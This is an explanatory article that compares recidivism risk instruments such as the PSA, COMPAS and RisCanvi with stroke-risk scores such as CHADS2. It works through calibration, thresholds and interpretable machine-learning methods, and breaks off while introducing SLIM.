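# Machine learning in recidivism prediction and stroke prediction: two cases of models used in public decisions

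## What do these models predict, and who decides with them?

Recidivism is a return to crime after an earlier offence. Courts, prisons and parole boards in many countries use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to offend again, and they weigh the estimate when they decide whom to release and on what terms. Doctors use similar models to estimate how likely a patient is to have a stroke. They use them mostly for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, because drugs can prevent many of the strokes it causes but can also cause harm.

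Both kinds of model use recorded facts about a person, called features, such as age, past arrests or past illnesses. The recorded outcome that a model predicts is called the label. To build the model, researchers take the files of people whose outcome they already know and work out which features went with it, and how strongly. Officials or doctors then apply the model to someone whose outcome lies in the future. In criminal justice, such a fixed procedure is usually called a risk assessment instrument. Few of these instruments involve machine learning in the strong sense, where a computer searches through many possible models for the one that fits best. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, found only one advanced system of that kind in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most of the others use older statistical methods.

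Parole boards used prediction before doctors did. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) traces the practice to the 1920s, when researchers tried to use age, race, earlier offences, employment, school grades and neighbourhood to predict who would succeed on parole. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the files of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois and gave each man a point for every factor associated with success. Today's instruments no longer include race, but they still use much of the rest of the list.

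Stroke prediction grew out of cohort studies, in which researchers enrol a large group of people, examine them every few years and record who falls ill. Because the group includes people who stay well, researchers can calculate rates of illness, which they couldn't do from hospital patients alone. The best-known cohort study began in 1948 in Framingham, Massachusetts, with 5,209 adults. In 1991 the Framingham researchers used decades of follow-up data to create a profile for estimating a person's risk of stroke.

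### Arrests, convictions and missed court dates

Recidivism instruments predict officially recorded events, most often arrests, as a stand-in for crime, because nobody has a record of all the crimes that people commit. The event and the time period vary between instruments. Zeng and colleagues used records of 33,796 people who left prisons in 15 US states in 1994 to predict whether police would arrest a prisoner within three years of release, and they built separate models for particular offences such as drug crime and domestic violence. According to a document from the National Criminal Justice Association, the Public Safety Checklist, a tool for people serving a sentence in the community, has separate scales for a new felony conviction, a new property arrest and a new arrest for an offence against a person. Many arrests never lead to a conviction, so the same person will usually have a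 lower risk of conviction than of arrest. A risk percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the event and the period it covers.

Soon after an arrest, a judge has to decide whether to release the defendant until the trial. A prominent American tool for this decision is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. It uses nine factors, which the R Street Institute (2023) lists: age, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, and six items on earlier convictions, missed court dates and incarceration. From these it predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence. The predictions cover the period until the court disposes of the case, according to Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), so two defendants with the same score may be at risk for quite different lengths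 of time. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports the tool, advises each area in *How the PSA Works* to draw up its own table matching scores to release conditions. The same score can therefore bring different conditions in different counties, and the judge still makes the final decision.

At sentencing, a judge decides how long the person should be imprisoned. A 1984 US federal statute requires courts to consider the need "to protect the public from further crimes of the defendant". Jed Rakoff, a federal judge writing in The New York Review of Books, recalls that most judges used to assess this need by looking at age and criminal history, and calls the result educated guesswork. Many states now allow judges to consider an algorithmic score, such as the one from the commercial product COMPAS. Federal sentencing guidelines use the Criminal History Category, which Zeng and colleagues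 count as a predictive score.

Prison administrators use scores too. In Catalonia, for instance, an instrument called RisCanvi informs decisions about prisoners' leave. Parole boards consult scores when they consider early release, and in Louisiana a prisoner can be ineligible for parole because of a score. After release, a score may be used to decide how closely an officer supervises the person or what happens if the person breaks a condition. Scores may also be used to decide who gets a place on a rehabilitation programme or help from social services, where a high score can work in the person's favour.

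### Atrial fibrillation and the drugs that prevent clots

NHS England estimates in its *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) that atrial fibrillation affects about 2% of adults. Some of them have no symptoms. *The Left Atrial Appendage* explains that in atrial fibrillation, the upper left chamber of the heart stretches and scars, and a small pouch attached to it stops emptying properly. Blood slows down in the pouch and can clot. If a clot travels to the brain, it can block an artery and cause a stroke. NHS England puts the risk of stroke for people with atrial fibrillation at five times that of the general population and attributes 20–30% of all strokes to the condition.

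Anticoagulants make blood clot less readily and can prevent around two thirds of the strokes that atrial fibrillation causes. Because they act on the whole body, they also make bleeding in the gut or skull more likely and harder to stop. Doctors now prefer the newer direct oral anticoagulants to warfarin, the old standard drug, which carries a greater risk of serious bleeding. A patient who was never going to have a stroke gets only the bleeding risk. Doctors can't identify these patients in advance, so they use a score to estimate each patient's risk of stroke.

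The most widely used score for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation is CHA2DS2-VASc, a successor to the simpler CHADS2. It adds up points for age, sex and a handful of illnesses, to a maximum of nine. *Atrial fibrillation* (2021), the guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), recommends that doctors offer an anticoagulant at a score of 2 or more and consider one for men who score 1. European cardiologists dropped the point for being female in 2024; they recommend treatment at 2, suggest considering it at 1 and advise against it at 0, where the risk of bleeding matters more, according to *Timing of stroke risk reassessment in atrial fibrillation patients*. The American guideline of 2023 recommends treatment when the yearly risk of stroke reaches 2%, which *Antithrombotic management in left sided- ablation and appendage device-closure procedures* equates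 to a score of 2 for men and 3 for women.

A woman of 68 with atrial fibrillation and none of the listed illnesses would get different advice under each guideline. She gets one point for her age and one for her sex. An English doctor should offer her the drug, a doctor following the European guideline should consider it, and in the United States her score is too low for the firm recommendation.

Until August 2026, no randomised trial had tested the newer drugs on people at her level of risk. In the SINGLE-AF trial, researchers in South Korea assigned 1,803 patients, men with a score of 1 and women with a score of 2, to a direct oral anticoagulant or to no anticoagulant. After two years, 0.5% of the treated group and 1.5% of the untreated group had suffered a stroke, a clot elsewhere in the body, a major bleed or death from cardiovascular disease (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). Major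 bleeding was no more common with the drug. The American College of Cardiology's *SINGLE-AF* (2026) reports 3 strokes in the treated group and 10 in the untreated group. That is one stroke fewer for about every 130 people treated, though the investigators urge caution because there were so few events. The trial still provides direct evidence on where to set the threshold for treatment. Courts have trouble getting equivalent evidence because judges cannot randomly choose who goes to prison.

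### One hundred imagined people

The same few measures describe how good a model is in either field. Suppose 100 people have just left prison and a model has predicted each person's risk of arrest within three years. The table shows what then happened to them.

| Predicted risk | People | Had the outcome | Did not have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 15 |
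| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The same table, with every number unchanged, can also describe 100 people with atrial fibrillation who take no anticoagulant, where the outcome is a stroke within ten years. A steady risk of 3.5% a year adds up to about 30% over ten years, leaving aside deaths from other causes.

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 30%. Real base rates depend heavily on which outcome is used as the label. In Pierce County, Washington, 32.5% of people on pretrial release missed a court date and 29.3% had a new arrest, but only 8.3% had a new arrest for violence, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research.

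Calibration is agreement between the predicted risk and what happened. The imagined model is perfectly calibrated because 6 of the 40 people with a predicted risk of 15% had the outcome, which is exactly 15%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that few studies of criminal risk instruments report calibration, which is odd given that judges read the scores as statements about risk.

To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which a person counts as high risk. At a threshold of 50%, the model classes 30 of 100 people as high risk. Of the 70 people who never had the outcome, 15 are in the high-risk class, so the false positive rate is 15/70, or 21%. Of the 30 who did have it, the model classed 15 as low risk, so the false negative rate is 15/30, or 50%. With the same model and a threshold of 30%, the high-risk class grows to 60 people, the false negative rate falls to 6/30,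 or 20%, and the false positive rate rises to 36/70, or 51%. People can easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of the high-risk class that did not have the outcome. At the 50% threshold, that share is 15/30, or 50%, while the false positive rate is 21%.

Accuracy, the share of people the model classifies correctly, is a poor measure of the model's performance. At the 50% threshold the model classifies 70 people correctly, but a rule that called everybody low risk would do the same.

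For this reason researchers often prefer the AUC ("area under the curve"), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen person who had the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The person with the outcome has the higher score in 1,131 of them and the two tie in 618, so the AUC is (1,131 + 309)/2,100, or about 0.69. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial instruments had AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so the imagined model ranks people about as well as they do. Because the AUC measures only ranking, doubling every risk in the table would leave it at 0.69, even though half the people then given a risk of 100% would not have the outcome.

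### An offer and a burden

Suppose a clinic and a parole board both adopt the 30% threshold. The clinic offers a drug to 60 people, 24 of whom would have a stroke without it. If all 60 take the drug, it prevents about 16 of those strokes. The 36 people who would not have had a stroke take a drug they did not need and run some risk of bleeding. The parole board keeps 60 people in prison. This prevents or postpones up to 24 arrests, but it also keeps 36 people locked up who would not have been arrested within the three years if released.

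At a threshold of 2, the stroke score has a false negative rate of 8% and a false positive rate of 77%. NICE's guideline committee chose it over ATRIA, a score with better overall accuracy, because ATRIA missed more of the people who would have a stroke. The committee judged that giving an unnecessary anticoagulant does less harm than withholding one that is needed. Few people would accept a parole rule with the same false positive rate, which would keep in prison 77 of every 100 prisoners who would never be arrested again.

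The medical figure is tolerable partly because of the size of the harm and partly because of who agrees to it. When a patient has a high stroke score, the doctor offers treatment and discusses the risks of stroke and bleeding, and the patient can say no. The patient who might bleed is also the one who might be spared a stroke. A high recidivism score usually leads to bail conditions, a longer sentence or another year before release. The person cannot refuse these, and the benefit goes to other people. Rakoff objects that sentencing by predicted risk gives defendants extra punishment for crimes they have not committed. The usual defence is that the sentence protects the public and stays within the limits the legislature set for the crime the defendant did commit.

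Defenders of the instruments argue more persuasively that judges predict reoffending anyway. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge whose book on sentencing algorithms Rakoff was reviewing, felt that the law obliged her to assess each defendant's likelihood of reoffending, and she admits she still does not know whether her assessments were right. Without a score, judges must still make that assessment, but they rely on a private guess. A low score can also help a defendant be released, and in Pierce County 61% of people scored between 1 and 3 on the PSA's six-point scale for new arrests.

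A low stroke score can also make a treatment harder to get. In CADTH's *Final CDEC Recommendation* (2013), a Canadian expert committee recommended that drug plans list the anticoagulant apixaban for patients with a CHADS2 score of at least 1 who had not managed well on warfarin, which excluded anyone with a score of 0. In England, payments encourage treatment instead. General practices earn up to 12 points, which convert into payments, for scoring their patients with atrial fibrillation, and up to 12 more for prescribing an anticoagulant to those who score 2 or above. The second payment starts when 70% of those patients have a prescription and reaches its maximum at 95%, so a practice can earn slightly more when a hesitant patient agrees to treatment.

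Those payments are also why using the stroke score counts as a public decision, although a consultation looks private. Courts and parole boards plainly act for the state. In a consultation, the doctor and patient use a threshold of 2 that a public body chose. In setting it, a committee decided for everyone in England how many unnecessary prescriptions to accept for each stroke prevented. NICE's *Quality statement 1* says the commissioners who buy local health services should have written protocols to ensure that people who score 2 or more are offered treatment.

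## How does a person's record become a score, and the score a decision?

A doctor can work out a stroke score in her head. CHADS2, the older of the two common scores, gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension (high blood pressure), age 75 or over and diabetes. It gives two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that clears by itself). The highest possible total is 6.

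A 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, hypertension, diabetes and a past transient ischaemic attack would get 4 points: 1 for hypertension, 1 for diabetes and 2 for the attack. Her age adds no points because she is under 75.

The same woman has 6 points on the newer score, CHA2DS2-VASc. Lip and colleagues (2010), who introduced it in *Refining clinical risk stratification for predicting stroke*, thought earlier schemes left out many risk factors because they relied on those found in drug trials. The newer score adds one point each for vascular disease, being 65 to 74 and being female, and doubles the points for being 75 or over. The woman gains one point for her age and one for her sex, though European cardiologists no longer count sex and would give her 5. Her risk is no higher at 6 than at 4, because the two scales count different things. The extra items matter most for healthier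 people. Without her three illnesses, she would have 0 on CHADS2 but 2 on CHA2DS2-VASc, which is enough for NICE to recommend an anticoagulant.

### Attaching a risk to the points

Four points must still be converted into a probability of stroke. Gage and colleagues introduced CHADS2 in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (2001). They set the points by merging two existing schemes, not by fitting a model to data, and then used patient records to estimate the stroke risk for each total. The records covered 1,733 people on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, who had been in hospital with atrial fibrillation and went home without warfarin. Over an average follow-up of about a year, 94 of them returned to hospital with a stroke.

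The researchers grouped the patients by score and estimated a yearly stroke rate for each group. The rate was 1.9% at a score of 0, 8.5% at 4 and 18.2% at 6, rising by a factor of about 1.5 with each extra point. Our patient's risk is therefore about 8.5% a year, if she resembles those patients. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 94 strokes across the seven groups. At a score of 6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 10.5% to 27.4%. Letham, Rudin and colleagues had a larger sample of 12,586 patients when they used machine learning to build a readable alternative to CHADS2 in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (2015).

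The points and the risks come from separate sources, so a health system can keep the points and replace the risks with rates from its own patients. The same is true of the best-documented instrument in criminal justice.

### A defendant on the published points

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up points separately for each of its three predictions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. A logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a person, and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of −2 gives about 12%.

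Each weight corresponds to an odds ratio, the number by which a feature multiplies the odds of the outcome. The PSA's designers seem to have rounded these odds ratios to whole numbers and used them as points. Adding the points is a shortcut, because combining odds ratios means multiplying them or adding their logarithms. The totals therefore need checking against real outcomes before anyone reads them as risks.

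Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for burglary, which his state does not class as violent. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), and one missed court date last year. He has never been to prison. The points come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash marks a fact that does not count towards that total.

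| Fact about the defendant | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No felony or violent conviction, no incarceration, no older missed date | 0 | 0 | 0 |
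| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Reported result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

The last row comes from conversion tables. A new-arrest total of 7 or 8 becomes a 5, and a total from 9 to 13 becomes a 6. The violence total is converted only to a yes-or-no flag, which is "yes" at 4 points or more.

This arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits court staff from calculating the scores that way, to avoid mistakes. It also requires every report to show the defendant's result on all nine factors, so a defence lawyer can spot a wrong entry.

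The pending charge accounts for 3 of the man's 7 points toward his new-arrest score, more than any other item on the list, although no court has yet convicted him of it. Without the charge, he would have 4 points and a score of 3. If he were a year older and the charge were still pending, he would have 5 points and a score of 4.

The consequences of his scores depend on the local table of release conditions. Under the Montana Judicial Branch's *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), a score of 4 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest put him at Release Level 2. He must check in with a case manager once a month, in addition to receiving court reminders and following the basic rules that apply to everybody. Without the pending charge, he would be at Level 1 and have no check-ins. The judge can depart from the table, for instance when the charge is serious or the violence flag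 is set.

Montana also prints what happened to people with each score in cases that closed from 2023 to 2025. The arrest rate was 10% for people who scored 1 for new arrest, 43% for those who scored 5, and 54% for those who scored 6. A judge would be badly wrong to take "5 out of 6" to mean that the man would almost certainly offend again.

### COMPAS and its ten steps

Nobody outside the company that owns COMPAS can draw up such a table for it. *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica investigation that began the dispute over COMPAS and race, reported that the company treats the calculations as proprietary. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) also notes that the full models are not available, and lists Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Wyoming and New Mexico among the states that use COMPAS.

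The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), by the developer Northpointe, gives the form of the equation for violent recidivism but not the values of the weights. The equation has five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking the terms of supervision, and problems with work and education. The software multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Both ages have negative weights, so the score falls as either age rises. The general recidivism scale relies mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and signs of delinquency in youth.

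equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, issued in 2018 under the company's new name, says that the COMPAS risk assessment has six inputs, not the 137 often attributed to it because of the length of its questionnaire. It calls the larger figure a serious error and says that most of the questions concern a person's needs, such as housing or treatment. The company is partly right, but some of the six inputs combine answers to several questions. According to the guide, the violence scale uses 28 items.

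The guide shows with an example how heavily age counts. A man of 51, first arrested at 33, has several arrests for violence and is in the top tenth for violent history, but has no record of breaking supervision. His score for future violence is 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be 8.

These scores from 1 to 10 are ranks. The software compares a person's total with those of a norm group, a large sample of other offenders, and reports which tenth of the group the total falls in. At a score of 4, about 60% of the norm group look riskier and 30% less risky. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The agency that buys the software can choose the norm group, such as people in prison or on probation, so the same answers can produce a different score at another agency. Northpointe warns that a low score relative to a very violent norm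 group does not necessarily mean a low risk of violence.

To find the risk that a rank represents, someone has to follow up the people who received it. New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, did this for people on probation. It found rearrest rates of 16.9% in the low class, 32.7% in the medium class and 53.8% in the high class, so a person classed as high risk had slightly more than an even chance of being arrested again.

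### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009. It has 43 features, as Singh and Castillo (2026) explain in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. Twenty, such as the age at which the prisoner first committed crimes, are static, meaning he can't change them. The other 23, such as his level of education, are dynamic, and progress on them should in principle lower the risk. The result is a low, medium or high risk level, which prison staff consider when assessing him for parole, a less restrictive regime or a rehabilitation programme.

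Many of the features are judgements rather than recorded facts. El País (2021) reported that some 800 psychologists, lawyers, social workers and other staff regularly used the program, and that their ratings feed into it alongside the prison's own records. Two assessors would have much less room to disagree about the PSA's nine facts.

RisCanvi makes five predictions. In an audit, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), the data firm Dribia found that the software uses logistic regression for only two of them, general recidivism and breach of sentence. For violent recidivism, violence in prison and self-harm, it adds up points that experts chose in 2010. Singh and Castillo, by contrast, describe RisCanvi as a logistic regression.

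Most prisoners go through a ten-factor screening before anyone fills in all 43 factors. In the screening for violence in prison, a history of violence adds 3 points, a lack of money adds 2, and being convicted rather than awaiting trial subtracts 3. In Dribia's example, a convicted man with a violent past and no money has 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 points, which is below the threshold of 5, so he is rated low risk. The same man awaiting trial would have 5 points and reach the threshold.

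Almost all these instruments calculate a score by adding numbers together. Dribia counts logistic regression as artificial intelligence, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat it as classical statistics, so whether RisCanvi is "AI" depends on the definition used. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found one exception at Pennsylvania's parole board, which uses a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many separately built decision trees. They suggest that more complex methods can improve predictions only slightly in this field because the inputs are few and simple, and that courts may be put off by models that are hard to follow.

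### When is a stroke risk high enough to treat?

A probability doesn't tell anyone what to do. For that, a doctor also needs to know how much good the treatment does and how much harm. Let *r* be the patient's yearly risk of stroke without the drug, *e* the share of strokes that the drug prevents, and *h* the yearly harm of taking it, measured in strokes. Treatment does more good than harm when

r × e > h, or equivalently r > h/e.

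For anticoagulants, *e* is about 2/3. Suppose the doctor and patient judge the extra bleeding to be as bad as 0.01 strokes a year. This would be right if the drug caused one extra bleed a year in every 100 patients and each bleed were as bad as a stroke, or if it caused two and each were half as bad. The threshold is then 0.01 ÷ (2/3) = 0.015, or 1.5% a year.

The 72-year-old woman's yearly stroke risk of 8.5% is far above the threshold. Among 100 women with her risk, the drug would prevent between five and six strokes a year and cause bleeding equal in harm to one stroke. She should still take it even if she minded bleeding five times as much.

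The value placed on bleeding relative to stroke matters more for people near the threshold. Valuing the bleeding at 0.02 strokes doubles the threshold to 3%. The American guideline's threshold of 2% corresponds to a value of about 0.013. A patient unusually prone to bleeding has a larger *h*, so the drug is justified only at a higher stroke risk.

The threshold also applies to the risk of stroke, not to the points. In Gage's Medicare patients, even a score of 0 went with a risk of 1.9%, so a doctor who trusted those rates and the 1.5% threshold would treat everyone. But those patients were old or ill enough to have been in hospital, so 1.9% is probably much too high for a healthy man of 50 who also scores 0. Attaching the wrong risk to a score can therefore do as much harm as choosing the wrong threshold.

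### Why detention has no agreed threshold

One can write the same inequality for keeping a defendant in jail until trial, with *r* as the risk of a new arrest, but it is much harder to assign values to its terms.

The share of arrests that detention prevents, *e*, is close to 1 only while the person is in jail. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance points to research indicating that pretrial detention can make later offending more likely. If so, detention postpones some arrests and adds others. The harm, *h*, includes lost liberty and often a lost job or home, and someone would have to express all of this in arrests. An arrest is a poor unit because it may be for shoplifting or for murder. No one person can weigh the harm against the benefit, as a patient can, and there is no generally accepted figure for trading one against the other.

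Any threshold still implies a figure for how much harm detention does compared with an arrest. Suppose that Montana jailed everyone who scored 5 or more on the scale for a new arrest, and that detention prevented every arrest. Among 100 people who scored exactly 5, the rule would prevent arrests for 43 and jail 57 who would not have been arrested. A legislature could defend it only if it thought jailing a person until trial did less than half as much harm as one arrest. Some people would accept this for violent crime, but hardly anyone would for shoplifting. The data can't determine how to weigh these harms, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call the choice of threshold normative.

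Many of the people who design these systems leave detention out of the table that converts scores into decisions. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success* says that an area's table should never include it. In Montana, the initial decision to detain depends on whether the charge is a capital one, and the scores affect only the conditions of release. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's sample table does presume detention, but only for some defendants charged with violent felonies.

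The remaining thresholds, between levels of supervision, are also policy choices. According to a footnote to Montana's table, the conditions reflect how members of an advisory committee allocated the state's pretrial resources. The burglary defendant's monthly check-in therefore depends partly on how many case managers there are.

The Catalan thresholds reflect a different preference from NICE's threshold for the stroke score. On the full scale for general recidivism, counting only the "high" level as a prediction of reoffending, Dribia found a false positive rate of 6% and a false negative rate of 81%. The rates for NICE's threshold are 77% and 8%. Catalonia therefore wrongly labels few prisoners as high risk but misses most of those who reoffend. Euronews (2024), reporting on the audit, attributed such misses to "political decisions". Dribia advises against setting the thresholds by calculation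 alone and recommends that experts who know how prisons use the scores review the thresholds.

At least one threshold in the system does not look deliberate. The documentation gives a threshold of 3.20 for the breach-of-sentence screening, but Dribia found 0.97 in the running code. A breach follows only about one assessment in 200 within six months, and the screening had put none of those cases in the high-risk class.

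## How can machine learning produce a model that people can read?

Experts chose the points for CHADS2, and the designers of the Public Safety Assessment seem to have rounded the results of a regression. Both instruments are interpretable models, meaning a person can follow them from the inputs to the prediction. But nobody searched for the most accurate model of that size, and rounding can seriously distort a model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a regression with the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the model gives the three strongest features equal weight and ignores the other three.

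Machine learning involves a search that often ends in a black-box model, one too complicated for a person to follow. A random forest, for example, may contain 500 decision trees. Two research teams, one working on stroke and the other on recidivism, used a computer search to find models as short as the ones experts write by hand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin was a member of both teams.

### Finding a short list of rules

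Letham and colleagues predicted strokes with a decision list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person gives the prediction. In their introductory example, which covers the passengers and crew of the Titanic, the first rule is that an adult man had a 21% chance of surviving. If the person was not an adult man, the chance was 44% in third class, 96% in first class, and 88% for everyone else. The 44% applies only to women and children because the first rule already covers the men, so the order of the rules matters.

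Older programs such as CART and C5.0 build similar models greedily. They pick the question that best separates the outcomes, split the data by the answer and repeat, without revising earlier choices. A poor first question can therefore make the rest of the model worse. Letham and colleagues showed this with finished games of noughts and crosses, where a player can win in eight ways. Their method found all eight and classified every unseen board correctly, compared with 94% for C5.0 and 90% for CART.

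The Bayesian Rule Lists method starts by collecting possible rules. A standard algorithm finds every condition or pair of conditions, such as "diabetes" or "diabetes and heart disease", that applies to at least 10% of the patients. In the stroke study, it found about 2,200 candidates. The 10% minimum ensures that each candidate rule is based on many patients, but it also excludes rare conditions, however dangerous they are.

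The 2,200 candidates can form more than 10^20 different lists of six rules. To compare the lists, the method multiplies each list's prior by its likelihood. The prior is the list's probability before anyone looks at the outcomes, and the likelihood measures how well the list fits those outcomes. Their product is proportional to the list's posterior probability.

The prior favours short lists with short rules. Letham and colleagues set the expected number of rules to 3 and the expected number of conditions per rule to 1, and used the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, to spread the probability around those values. Together, all three-rule lists have a prior probability of 22%, compared with 5% for six-rule lists and less than 0.1% for ten-rule lists. A rule is twice as likely to have one condition as two. Rules with the same number of conditions are equally likely, so the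 prior reflects no medical opinion about which illnesses matter.

A single long list is at a much greater disadvantage than these figures suggest. Each extra rule multiplies the number of possible lists by about 2,000, and the probability assigned to each length is divided among all the lists of that length. An extra rule therefore has to improve the fit a great deal to be worth including.

For the likelihood, suppose that a rule catches *n* patients, of whom *s* had a stroke and *f* did not. If every level of risk was equally plausible beforehand, the rule contributes

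s! × f! / (n + 1)!

and the likelihood of the whole list is the product of these contributions. A rule that catches ten patients, nine of whom had a stroke, contributes 1/110. If five of the ten had a stroke, it contributes only 1/2,772. A list does well when its rules sort patients into groups with mostly the same outcome.

No computer can check 10^20 lists, so the method samples them. It begins with a random list and repeatedly tries a random change: moving a rule, adding one from the candidates, or removing one. The computer usually keeps the new list if it has a higher posterior probability. It sometimes keeps a worse list too, but less often the worse the list is. Accepting worse lists for a while lets the search recover from a bad early choice, which a greedy program can't do.

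Over a long search, the computer visits each list roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Letham and colleagues ran three searches from different starting points until the results agreed, which usually took 50,000 steps, and discarded the first half of each search.

They then had to pick one list to print. The prior can make the most probable list overall much shorter than the typical sampled list. So they calculated the average number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule across the samples, and chose the most probable list among those close to both averages.

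The risk attached to each rule comes from a simple count. If a rule catches *n* patients and *s* of them had a stroke, the estimated risk is

(1 + s) / (2 + n).

For 23 strokes among 100 patients, the estimate is (1 + 23)/(2 + 100) = 24/102, or 23.5%. The added numbers act like two imaginary patients, one with a stroke and one without. They barely change the estimate for 100 patients, but they prevent overconfident estimates for small groups. If none of ten patients had a stroke, the estimate would be 1/12, or 8.3%, instead of zero. The same calculation also gives a range of uncertainty, roughly 16% to 32% for 23 strokes in 100 patients.

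### The stroke list

Letham and colleagues used insurance records from Medicaid, the American public programme for people on low incomes. They included every patient with a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and at least a year of records both before and after it. Of these 12,586 patients, 1,786, or 14%, had a stroke in the year after the diagnosis. The features were age, sex and whether each of 4,146 drugs and conditions appeared in the patient's record before the diagnosis.

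To test the method on patients it had not learned from, the researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the patients into five parts, built a list from four of them, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test. One of the five lists is the one they published:

| Step | First description that fits the patient | Risk of stroke within a year | 95% interval |
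|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| 2 | Cerebrovascular disorder (indicates an earlier stroke) | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| 3 | Transient ischaemic attack | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| 4 | Blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| 5 | Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
| 6 | Aged 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
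| 7 | Everyone else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

The 72-year-old woman from the previous section has hypertension, diabetes and a past transient ischaemic attack. If her record contains neither paralysis nor a cerebrovascular disorder, the attack places her at step 3 of the list, where the risk is 23.8%. Without the attack, she would be at step 7, where the risk is 8.7%. Her hypertension and diabetes do not affect her risk on the list, but they account for two of her four points on CHADS2, and without them her yearly risk on that score would fall from 8.5% to 4.0%.

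The list gives her nearly three times the risk that CHADS2 does. Much of the gap probably comes from the data, because 14% of the Medicaid patients had a stroke within a year, compared with about 5% of the patients used to calculate the CHADS2 figures over a similar period. A doctor using the list elsewhere would need to check its percentages against local patients, as with the points.

The five lists had the same length and shared many of their rules. They ranked patients better than the scores doctors use, as the average AUCs on the test patients show:

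| Model | AUC | Minutes to build |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled lists together | 0.775 | 21 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 699 |
| Lasso (logistic regression that drops weak features) | 0.767 | 0.05 |
| Single decision list | 0.756 | 21 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 | – |
| CART | 0.704 | 13 |
| C5.0 | 0.704 | 3 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.677 | – |

The single list's AUC was within 0.02 of the random forest's, a small loss for a model that fits on an index card. Its lead over CHADS2 is less certain. The researchers built and tested the list on the same database, which gave it an advantage over CHADS2, which came from other patients. The lead also nearly disappeared among men, with an AUC of 0.738 for the list and 0.730 for CHADS2, a difference much smaller than the variation between the five tests. Among women, who made up two thirds of the patients, the list kept a lead of 0.03.

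The newer CHA2DS2-VASc did worse than CHADS2, the score it was meant to improve on. Letham and colleagues suspect that adding up its risk factors describes stroke risk poorly. They point to an earlier study that estimated a risk of 9.6% for patients who scored 7 and 6.7% for those who scored 8. Few patients score that high, so the drop may be due to chance, but the low AUC was calculated from data on thousands of patients.

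The model at the top of the table uses the whole posterior. For each patient, it averages the risks from all the sampled lists, so that more probable lists count for more. This raises the AUC by about 0.02 but loses the readability that made the method attractive. One list might place the woman under "transient ischaemic attack", another under a rule about her age, and a third under some drug she takes. Her risk is then an average over tens of thousands of lists, and no single rule accounts for it. Letham and colleagues suggest showing the user several of the lists as examples, but a doctor could not work out the prediction from them.

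### Points for released prisoners

Zeng and colleagues used a short table of points, a form that courts already know. Their method is the Supersparse Linear Integer Model, or SLIM. "Supersparse" means that the model uses very few features, and "integer" means that the points are whole numbers. Ustun and Rudin had introduced the method for medicine in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015), and used it to screen patients for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep.

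SLIM looks for the table of points that makes the following sum as small as possible:

share of people misclassified + C × number of features + a tiny penalty on the size of the points.

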